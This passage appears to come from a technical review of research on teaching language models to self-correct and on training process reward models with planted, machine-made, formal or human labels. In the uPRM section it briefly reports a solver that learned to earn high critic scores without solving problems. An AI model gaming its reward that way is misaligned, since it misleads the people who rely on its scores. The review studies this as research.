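| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Even in multiplication, where Qwen noticed most natural errors, it repaired only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. The test didn't count how often a model withdrew a correct step, so these figures measure recall but not false alarms.

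Models often admitted a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again, though it is unclear how often. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of its failed corrections in multiplication. But they also report that models which noticed an error without repairing it almost always repeated it. If that was true of Qwen, repeats would make up about 63% of its failures, because it missed 22% of the natural errors and noticed another 38% without repairing them. Sampling less predictable continuations didn't significantly improve Qwen's repairs.

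*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that training Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic self-corrections made it retry more often but not succeed more often. However, the researchers were disturbing the model's internal state throughout the test, which may have limited its success.

Training on planted errors raised overall accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 points. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma. Self-correction probably doesn't explain all of Qwen's gain. If Qwen noticed only 8% of its errors, self-correction could have fixed at most 8% of the puzzles it would otherwise have failed, unless it caught some errors several steps later, which the test didn't count.

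### Was the right kind of error missing?

Differences between the planted errors and the natural ones can't explain most of the failure. Wu and colleagues collected 100 multiplication solutions with natural errors, went back to the step before each error, and had the program plant 10,000 errors there. The exact natural error appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. A single match in 10,000 is weak evidence of coverage, but for 70% of Qwen's errors the program produced the exact wrong step more than 15% of the time.

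They also considered whether checking a multiplication step might be as hard as doing it. They tested this with Sudoku because a move is much easier to check than to find. Qwen still detected few of the natural errors.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the cause is distribution shift, which also affects bug detectors on real code. The planted errors look like natural ones, but natural errors depend on the context in which a model makes them. The coverage test supports this only indirectly, because it starts from places where a model had already failed. In training, the program plants errors at random, mostly in steps that a capable model could have done correctly. Such a model can find the error by redoing the step and comparing the results. If the model can't do the step, it may get the same wrong number again and find no difference. This would also explain why models repeat errors they have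 just acknowledged. Other ways of choosing where to plant errors didn't help, but the paper doesn't describe them.

### Fake mistakes in grade-school problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found further evidence that a model's natural errors are especially hard for it to detect. They used artificial grade-school problems whose solutions define one quantity after another. The arithmetic is so simple that the main mistake is starting on a quantity before the values it depends on are known. A small detector that read the model's internal state predicted with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity was ready to be computed, but it caught only about 60% of the cases where the model had wrongly started on one.

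They then trained models from scratch on solutions that contain a wrong start, a marker that withdraws it, and then the correct step. Suppose a school has 3 classrooms with 4 desks each, and the solution defines the number of classrooms, then the desks per classroom, then the total. Starting with the total would be a real error, because the other two numbers aren't known yet.

Making true errors requires a program that tracks which quantities depend on which. Ye and colleagues therefore also tried "fake" errors, which insert a random later step of the solution and then withdraw it. In the example, the withdrawn step might be the total or the desks per classroom, even though the solution could just as well have begun with the desks. The table shows average accuracy over all test sets. The error rate is the chance that an error is inserted at each step, and every model trained on the same amount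 of text.

| Training solutions | Error rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 91.8% |
| True errors | 0.2 | 96.2% |
| True errors | 0.5 | 97.5% |
| Fake errors | 0.1 | 95.5% |
| Fake errors | 0.2 | 95.1% |
| Fake errors | 0.5 | 74.6% |

At low rates, fake errors worked almost as well as true ones, but at a rate of 0.5 they seriously hurt performance, probably because the model was then trained on too many examples of good steps being withdrawn. These examples are like equivalent mutants in mutation testing, and the model could handle only a limited number of them. Masking the errors made little difference. At a rate of 0.2, accuracy with true errors was 96.3% with the mask and 96.2% without it.

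The stage of training at which the model saw the errors mattered more. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on true errors with LoRA, which trains small additions to a frozen model. At an error rate of 0.2, this raised average accuracy to 92.9% at best. Continuing to train the whole model, on as much text as in its original training, raised it to 96.9%. Learning to self-correct may therefore require much more training than Wu and colleagues used, which was 10,000 updates of four solutions each.

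### Reinforcement learning from a flawed first step

In reinforcement learning, the solver must find a repair itself, without an example to imitate. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on 500 MATH problems. For some of these, the solver had to continue from a flawed first step written by GPT-4o-mini. The reward was 1 if the final answer was right and −1 otherwise.

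In one test problem about a regular heptagon, the planted step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, which comes to 252. No regular polygon has an interior angle of more than 180 degrees, so the solver could notice the error by checking the result. The correct formula, 180(n − 2)/n, gives about 129.

| Training | Ordinary problems solved | Solved after a flawed first step |
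|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning, no planted errors | 41% | 19% |
| With calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| With reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| With both | 41% | 24% |

The improvement from 19% to 24% is a difference of only five problems, because each test had 100. The standard error of each figure is about four points. Amjith and colleagues call the improvement substantial in their abstract, but they acknowledge that they can't draw strong conclusions. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the flawed steps in the test, so the improvement, if it is real, might not extend to other errors. The ordinary problems are a better test of whether the solver corrects its own mistakes, and training with planted errors did not improve results on them.

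*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts reinforcement learning partway through the model's own wrong answers instead of planting errors. The paper reports that this improved recovery from misleading early reasoning in a test on 131 problems.

### RISE: learning to avoid an error

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, introduced RISE, a method that uses planted errors to make mistakes less likely in the first place. A model attempts each problem five times, and a program selects one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then plants small errors in steps of the correct solution, for example by changing a number or deleting a term. The training data includes both pairs of complete solutions, where the errors are natural, and pairs of single steps, where they are planted.

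RISE trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. For a correct step s⁺ and its edited version s⁻, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^+)}{\pi_0(s^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^-)}{\pi_0(s^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability the model now gives to a step after reading the problem and the earlier steps, π_0 is the probability it gave before training, σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.4. The loss starts at 0.69. If the correct step becomes 1.5 times as likely and the wrong one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.50. It would also fall if both steps became less likely but the wrong one dropped further, so RISE adds a term to keep the correct step likely.

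The table gives results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct on MATH and on HumanEval, a programming benchmark that tests whether the training harmed other skills.

| Training | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 43.9% |
| Imitation of the correct solutions | 59.1% | 31.1% |
| DPO with natural errors | 58.2% | 45.1% |
| DPO with planted errors | 58.1% | – |
| DPO with both (RISE) | 59.9% | 47.5% |

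RISE gained 7.7 points on MATH, but only 1.7 of them came from adding planted errors to the natural ones. Imitating the correct solutions came within a point of RISE. RISE's advantage over imitation is clearer in programming, where imitation made performance considerably worse.

Xu and colleagues don't check whether an edited step is wrong, because they assume almost any edit to a calculation introduces an error. An edit that leaves the step correct does less harm in a solver's training data than in a critic's, since the solver only learns to prefer one correct version of the step to another.

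### Why the results disagree

| Study | Training | Source of the errors | What the solver learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | A program | Notice and repair |
| Ye and colleagues | Supervised training from scratch | A program | Withdraw and repair |
| Amjith and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | GPT-4o-mini | Reach the answer after a flawed step |
| Xu and colleagues | Preference training | The solver, partly on request | Avoid the error |

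Supervised training can't be the whole reason for the failure, because it worked in the grade-school setting. It also worked in *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), where a solver trained on its own failed attempts learned to return to an earlier step. This raised the share of 4×4 Sudoku puzzles solved by 17 to 18 percentage points over training on correct solutions alone. Reinforcement learning isn't always enough either. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that it didn't produce self-correction in Korean when the model reasoned poorly in that language.

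The source of the errors probably matters more. The artificial grade-school problems allow one main kind of natural error, and the program plants that kind. Beresnev and colleagues used the solver's own errors, though their larger model and its ability to delete a failed attempt may also have helped. Deleting the attempt can make the solver repeat it, so they also tested a version that leaves a short note about what went wrong.

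But even training a solver on its own errors may not teach it to correct itself. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, trained solvers on verified corrections. The solvers became better at predicting the corrections, but no better at recovering from errors when generating text freely.

Qiu and Agarwal also found evidence that a solver can recover from an error by starting again, without identifying what went wrong. When given a worked solution, Qwen3-4B recovered from 88.5% of flawed beginnings, compared with 66% without one. But when they gave models of three sizes the solution and asked whether a flawed beginning was correct so far, the models flagged at most 25.5% of the errors. The gain from flawed first steps may therefore reflect better recovery without better detection, and RISE doesn't require the solver to detect an error.

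A separate critic may find errors more easily than a solver checking itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this blind spot at 64.5% across fourteen open models, and notes that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. But the models that Wu and colleagues trained noticed most planted errors in their own output in the cases above, so authorship alone can't explain why they missed natural ones. To test whether shared weaknesses explain it, one could give those models natural errors from an unrelated solver. If they noticed these almost as often as planted errors, a critic might mainly need to differ from the solver it checks. If they missed them too, the critic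 would need more realistic training errors.

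## Critics trained on machine-made labels against critics trained on human labels

People labelled natural errors for PRM800K, but a program can label them too, or it can plant errors of its own. To measure what a critic loses when a program replaces the people, a researcher would train two critics under the same conditions:

- Both start from the same base model, because a stronger mathematician usually makes a better critic.
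- Both train on the same number of examples.
- Their training solutions come from the same source. Otherwise one critic may win because its solutions look more like those in the test.
- The test consists of natural errors that people have labelled. A test labelled by the program would favour the critic that learned from the program's labels.

None of the published comparisons below meets all four conditions. They also differ in what the machine did, since EurusPRM learned partly from injected errors and all the other critics below learned from natural ones.

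### EurusPRM-Stage2: injected errors after outcome training

EurusPRM is a pair of PRMs with 7 billion parameters each. Stage 1 learned only from whole solutions marked right or wrong. Its developers trained it so that its score for a step depends on how much training changed the probability of that step:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here π_φ is the probability that the trained model gives to step y_t after the earlier steps, π_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant. A step's score is 0.69β if training doubled its probability and −0.69β if training halved it. The step scores add up to the score of the whole solution, so labels for whole solutions are enough to train the model.

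For Stage 2, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct inserted subtle errors into correct solutions. The developers continued training Stage 1 on the resulting step labels, mixed with some labels for whole solutions.

In their January 2025 study of PRMs, Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team tested both stages of EurusPRM on ProcessBench, along with a PRM they had trained on PRM800K. They had started that PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is also EurusPRM's reference model. The table averages the results over ProcessBench's four subsets.

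| Critic | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 31.5% | 31.1% | 31.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 34.1% | 29.0% | 31.3 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 41.7% | 89.7% | 56.5 |

After training on injected errors, EurusPRM located slightly more natural errors in every subset but rejected more correct solutions in three of the four. F1 was almost unchanged because the two effects cancelled out.

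Zhang and colleagues also looked at the solutions in ProcessBench that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On these, average accuracy rose from 23.5% in Stage 1 to 27.4% in Stage 2. But this average gives the 7 such solutions from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Across all 521 solutions, Stage 1 located the error in 110 and Stage 2 in 112, while the PRM trained on human labels located it in 174.

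EurusPRM's developers reported a larger benefit when each stage picked the best of 64 solutions. Stage 2 picked a correct solution about 3 points more often, depending on the solver. However, the developers ranked solutions by their lowest step score for Stage 1 and by the sum of their step scores for Stage 2, which may explain the difference. When they used the scores to weight a vote instead, the two stages tied for two solvers and differed by 0.7 points for the third.

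The 25-point gap between EurusPRM-Stage2 and the human-labelled PRM is weak evidence about the effect of injected errors, because EurusPRM-Stage1, which was trained without them, was just as far behind. Most of the gap probably comes from the training method or from how EurusPRM's scores were converted into verdicts. The other evidence is also inconclusive. In the FG-PRM experiments, 12,000 solutions with injected errors beat 700 human-labelled ones by only a point, and people inserted the errors in CriticGPT's training data. A fairer experiment would train one critic on errors injected into correct PRM800K solutions and another on an equal number of natural errors from the same dataset.

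### Monte Carlo and judge labels on natural errors

Zhang and colleagues compared several sources of labels for natural errors. Qwen models wrote 860,000 solutions to problems with known answers. The researchers produced Monte Carlo labels for these solutions using Math-Shepherd's method, with eight continuations per step. They produced a second set of labels by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution and judge every step. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct separately on each of these two sets, on Math-Shepherd's own Monte Carlo labels, and on PRM800K.

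| Labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the judge's labels and the Monte Carlo labels on the new data, because only the labels differ. The judge's labels did better by 6.4 points. The human labels in PRM800K did better by another 10 points with less than a third as many examples, but they were for different solutions. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, yet its advantage over Monte Carlo labels was greatest on OlympiadBench, so familiarity with the test problems is unlikely to be the main reason for that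 advantage.

Monte Carlo labels worked best on easy GSM8K problems and badly on hard ones. On a hard problem, the solver often fails even after a correct step, which causes the step to be labeled as wrong, and the critic appears to have learned from these false labels. It accepted 54% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95% for the critic trained on the judge's labels and 86% for the one trained on human labels.

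The ranking reversed when the critics chose the best of eight solutions. The chosen answers were right 65.9% of the time for the critic trained on Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. Majority voting did better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test rewards a critic for accepting bad reasoning that leads to the right answer. The critic trained on Math-Shepherd caught 19 of the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind, compared with 174 for the critic trained on PRM800K. Choosing among solutions is therefore a poor test of how well a critic locates errors.

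The results of such tests also depend on how the step scores are combined. Because a Monte Carlo critic's scores predict whether the final answer will be correct, the last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same signs of error several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for Monte Carlo critics, while the product or the minimum worked better for critics trained on human or judge labels.

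### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues improved the Monte Carlo labels with a filter that keeps a solution only if the continuations and the judge model place the first error at the same step, or both indicate no error. If the judge marks step 3 as the first error but the continuations start to fail only at step 5, the filter discards the solution. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A critic trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter reduced the amount of training data but not the labelling work, because every solution still needed both kinds of label.

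In a larger experiment, the filter reduced 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. Critics trained on soft labels, the share of successful continuations, performed about as well as those trained on hard labels before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. A soft label of 5/8 on a correct step trains the critic to treat the step as partly wrong, although the solver may have failed later.

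The researchers also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed before a step counted as correct, and requiring only one worked best. Suppose a solver has a 20% chance of finishing a hard problem after a correct step. At least one of eight continuations then succeeds 83% of the time, but four or more succeed only 6% of the time. Requiring only one success therefore labels fewer correct steps as wrong. It also accepts wrong steps from which the solver recovers, though the judge can catch some of those.

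Zhang and colleagues used hard labels and the filter to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they released. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points more than the PRM trained from the same model on PRM800K. It also located the error in 290 of the 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The larger judge that helped label its training data scored 61.2. The critic may have done better because the filter removed many of the judge's mistakes.

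Machine labels did worse than human labels in the smaller experiment, but did better once the researchers filtered them and produced far more of them. The released model's data came from about 500,000 problems, compared with 12,000 for PRM800K, so its advantage doesn't show that each machine label is as good as a human one.

### Human and Monte Carlo labels in DeepCritic

*DeepCritic* compares human and machine-made labels for training a critic that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Both versions start from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, fine-tuned on 4,500 long critiques. Reinforcement learning then rewards each version with 1 for a correct final judgment and 0 otherwise. One version trains on 40,700 human-labeled examples from PRM800K, and the other on 14,200 examples with Monte Carlo labels.

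The Monte Carlo rule is stricter than Math-Shepherd's. In a solution with a wrong answer, a step counts as the first error only if every continuation from that step and from all later steps fails, and more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeed. The rule keeps a solution with a right answer only if more than half of the continuations from every intermediate step succeed. It discards unclear cases, much as the consensus filter does.

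| Training | MR-GSM8K | PRM800K test set | ProcessBench average | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 67.1 | 48.0 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| Monte Carlo labels | 77.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| Human labels | 77.3 | 60.1 | 66.3 | 67.1 |

The last column counts each of ProcessBench's four subsets as a separate test set. Training on Monte Carlo labels improved the ProcessBench score about two thirds as much as training on human labels, with about a third as many examples. The 4.3-point gap could come from differences in the number of examples, the solutions or the labels. The gap was widest on the MATH subset, at 7 points, which suggests that the PRM800K critic benefited from training on MATH problems.

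Both versions depend on human labels. The 4,500 critiques came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K. The experiment therefore shows how well Monte Carlo labels work when added to human ones, but not how well they would work alone.

### Repeated verification and training without labels

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used neither human labels nor known answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, checked every solution 16 times. A program then labeled each step by majority vote. For example, if 15, 14 and 5 of the 16 checks approved a solution's three steps, the labels were "correct", "correct" and "incorrect". The program then randomly chose one check that agreed with every majority label and used it as the training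 example.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 such examples and compared this method with others that used the same verifier.

| Method of labelling | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 |
| One check with the known answer in view | 66.4 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 |

Repeated checks were slightly more useful than showing the verifier the known answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a verifier that sees the answer tends to approve flawed steps in a correct solution and reject sound steps in an incorrect one.

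They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the machine's labels. A single check by the verifier matched their labels on 76% of the steps, and the vote matched on 89%. If the verifier had made mistakes independently, with a 24% chance on every step, the vote would have been right more than 97% of the time. The verifier must therefore get some steps wrong repeatedly, and more votes from the same model won't correct those mistakes.

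ScalePRM scored 67.5 and the Qwen team's PRM800K critic scored 56.5, but the Qwen team's critic has half as many parameters and a different base model. Rahman and colleagues didn't train a critic on human labels, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the labels.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* comes closer to a fair comparison. It trains Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on PRM800K's solutions, once with the human labels and once without any. The version trained without labels, called uPRM, learns from the original model's probabilities. For each proposed error, the method inserts a plus sign after every step before the error and a minus sign after the error, then measures the probability the original model assigns to those signs. It scores about 13 solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and trains uPRM to select error positions with high scores.

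When the two critics chose among eight solutions, uPRM averaged 60.1% and the critic trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. All ten PRMs in the test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the near tie is little evidence that the two are equally good. The paper reports a ProcessBench score only for uPRM, which averages 48.4 over the four subsets, and says uPRM may be worse at locating errors than the best supervised PRMs. ScalePRM started from the same base model and scored 19 points higher than uPRM, so a stronger verifier's labels are probably much better training data than a model's own probabilities.

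The critics differed more clearly when they supplied the reward for training a solver. With the human-labelled critic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed within 50 updates because the solver learned to earn high scores without solving the problems. With uPRM, training finished normally. The two critics also learned by different methods, so the human labels may not have caused the collapse. But the result shows that the critic best at locating errors need not provide the safest reward.

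### FoVer: steps checked by Z3 and Isabelle

Unlike a judge model, which can approve a false step, a formal checker applies fixed rules. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, used two such checkers in their system, FoVer. The solver Z3 determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks proofs written in a formal language.

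Suppose that A implies B, B implies C, and A is true, and a model has to show that C is true. It writes two steps:

1. A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
2. B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

Z3 checks a step by assuming that its premises are true and its conclusion is false. For step 1, this leads to a contradiction, so the step is correct. For step 2, there is no contradiction, because A and B could be true while C is false. Step 2 is wrong because it cites the wrong rule, although C does follow from the original premises.

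Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the solutions, so the errors are natural, although they occur in formal language. The dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Z3 labelled the 20,000 from logic problems, and Isabelle labelled the 20,000 from proofs about grade-school mathematics. Kamoi and colleagues preferred this approach to using planted errors, which they consider artificial.

They fine-tuned the same two models on these labels and tested them on ordinary mathematical text from ProcessBench. The AUROC, which is the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen correct step higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. The critics had therefore learned something from formal proofs that also applies to ordinary language. The gains were only 1.7 and 1.4 points when the critics chose among seven solutions to mathematics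 problems.

These gains are over untrained models, so they don't show how formal labels compare with human ones. Kamoi and colleagues also tested FoVer against existing PRMs, including one trained on PRM800K, and describe the results as competitive. However, those PRMs differ from FoVer in more than their labels.

### LeanPRM: formal checks of ordinary proofs

FoVer's training solutions are formal, while a critic usually has to read ordinary prose. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, prove given theorems in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence with code for Lean, another proof assistant, that is meant to carry out the same reasoning. The model doesn't find out whether its code works, so it can't repair its mistakes.

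Lean then checks the code in order. Every sentence before the first failure gets the label "correct", and the failing sentence and all later ones get "incorrect". In one model-written proof of an inequality, a sentence equates an expression with a weighted sum of three squares. The first coefficient is wrong, so Lean can't confirm the identity, and that sentence becomes the first wrong step. The trained critic receives only the theorem and the sentences.

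Lean may also reject a sound argument because the code is bad. A second call to a language model reads Lean's message, tries once to repair any syntax error, and classifies the failure. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of these false alarms came from formal problems, such as rewriting an equation in the wrong direction, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was a formal problem.

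The dataset also excludes proofs in which the failing step contained words that revealed the error, such as "invalid" or "does not follow". Such words appeared in 55% of the incorrect proofs generated by an earlier procedure, compared with 2.3% for the final procedure. The finished dataset has 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 labelled steps.

The remaining error labels are still less reliable than Lean's exactness suggests. Lean may be right that the code fails, but a language model decides whether the corresponding sentence in the proof is also wrong. Opus 5 examined 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, and judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound. These two classes make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs.

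Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on this dataset and, separately, on PRM800K. Each critic received 500 updates of 64 proofs or solutions with the same settings. For a proof with an error, the reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,[\text{verdict correct}]$$

R_c is the share of correct steps that the critic labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The bracket equals 1 if the verdict on the whole proof is right. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the critic flags only step 6. Then R_c is 1, R_i is 0.5, and the reward is 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. Because the formula multiplies the two shares, a critic can't earn the first part by giving every step the same label, unless the first step is wrong.

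| Benchmark | Untrained | PRM800K labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench: all steps labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify: balanced accuracy on whole solutions | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench: first error located | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy on whole proofs | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench: F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The Lean-trained critic won on four of the five benchmarks, but the benchmarks are not equally informative. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline and Claude models as that critic's training data. PRMBench consists of edited steps, although its link to PRM800K should have favoured the other critic. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench provide the best evidence for Lean labels because they contain difficult proofs from outside the pipeline.

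On ProcessBench, training on Lean labels barely helped, and the critic trained on human labels scored 8.1 points higher. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of this gap to different definitions of an error. Lean rejects any step it can't justify, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. In a separate longer run, the number of steps that the critic flagged too early rose from 158 to 379. This fits their explanation, but the training data also changed during that run. ProcessBench's short solutions also resemble those in PRM800K.

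The researchers note that they didn't train a critic on the same proofs with labels from a judge model, so they can't say how much of the gain comes from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs. PRM800K contains short solutions by older models, while LeanPRM contains proofs by recent Claude models, and most of the benchmarks on which the Lean-trained critic did better also test proofs. Both critics were trained for the same number of updates, which covered the 10,264 Lean training proofs about three times but less than half of PRM800K.

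As a control, a third Qwen3-4B was trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. It became better at solving them but no better at judging proofs, so general practice in mathematics can't explain the improvement.

The practical gain was small. When choosing among 16 proofs of an Olympiad problem, the Lean-trained critic picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K-trained critic and 32.4% for random choice.

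### The comparisons side by side

"People's labels" in this table means that the test consists of natural errors or complete proofs that people have judged. The last two columns give the scores of the critic trained on machine-made labels and the critic trained on human labels. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Machine-made data | Same base model | Same amount of data | Same solutions | People's labels | Test | Machine | Human |
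|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage2, injected errors | Probably | Unclear | No | Yes | ProcessBench | 31.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen study, Monte Carlo | Yes | No, machine has more | No | Yes | ProcessBench | 40.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen study, judge model | Yes | No, machine has more | No | Yes | ProcessBench | 46.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, consensus | Yes | No, machine has more | No | Yes | ProcessBench | 73.5 | 56.5 |
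| DeepCritic, Monte Carlo | Yes | No, human has more | No | Yes | ProcessBench | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| ScalePRM, repeated checks | No | No | No | Yes | ProcessBench | 67.5 | 56.5 |
| uPRM, no labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Best of eight | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| FoVer, Z3 and Isabelle | No human-labelled twin | – | – | Yes | ProcessBench (AUROC) | 85.8 | – |
| LeanPRM, Lean | Yes | Same updates, fewer proofs | No | Yes | ProcessBench | 74.9 | 83.0 |
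| LeanPRM, Lean | Yes | Same updates, fewer proofs | No | Yes | IMO-GradingBench | 66.4 | 57.0 |

The computation needed per label varies even among the automatic methods. With eight continuations per step, Monte Carlo labelling of a ten-step solution takes 80 model calls, while ScalePRM uses 16 and a judge can label all ten steps in one. Consensus filtering needs the 80 continuations and the judge's call, then discards about 60% of the solutions, so it takes about 200 calls for each ten-step solution it keeps. LeanPRM makes at least two calls for each of about 17,800 theorems, or roughly one call for every four labels in the finished dataset, though it calls expensive models. FoVer needs no model calls for labelling once a solution exists in the right format. Training uPRM took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for the critic with human labels, so doing without human labels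 took about ten extra GPU-hours. Human labelling is still the slowest option. Injecting an error may take only one or two calls, but checking that it is a real error takes additional work.
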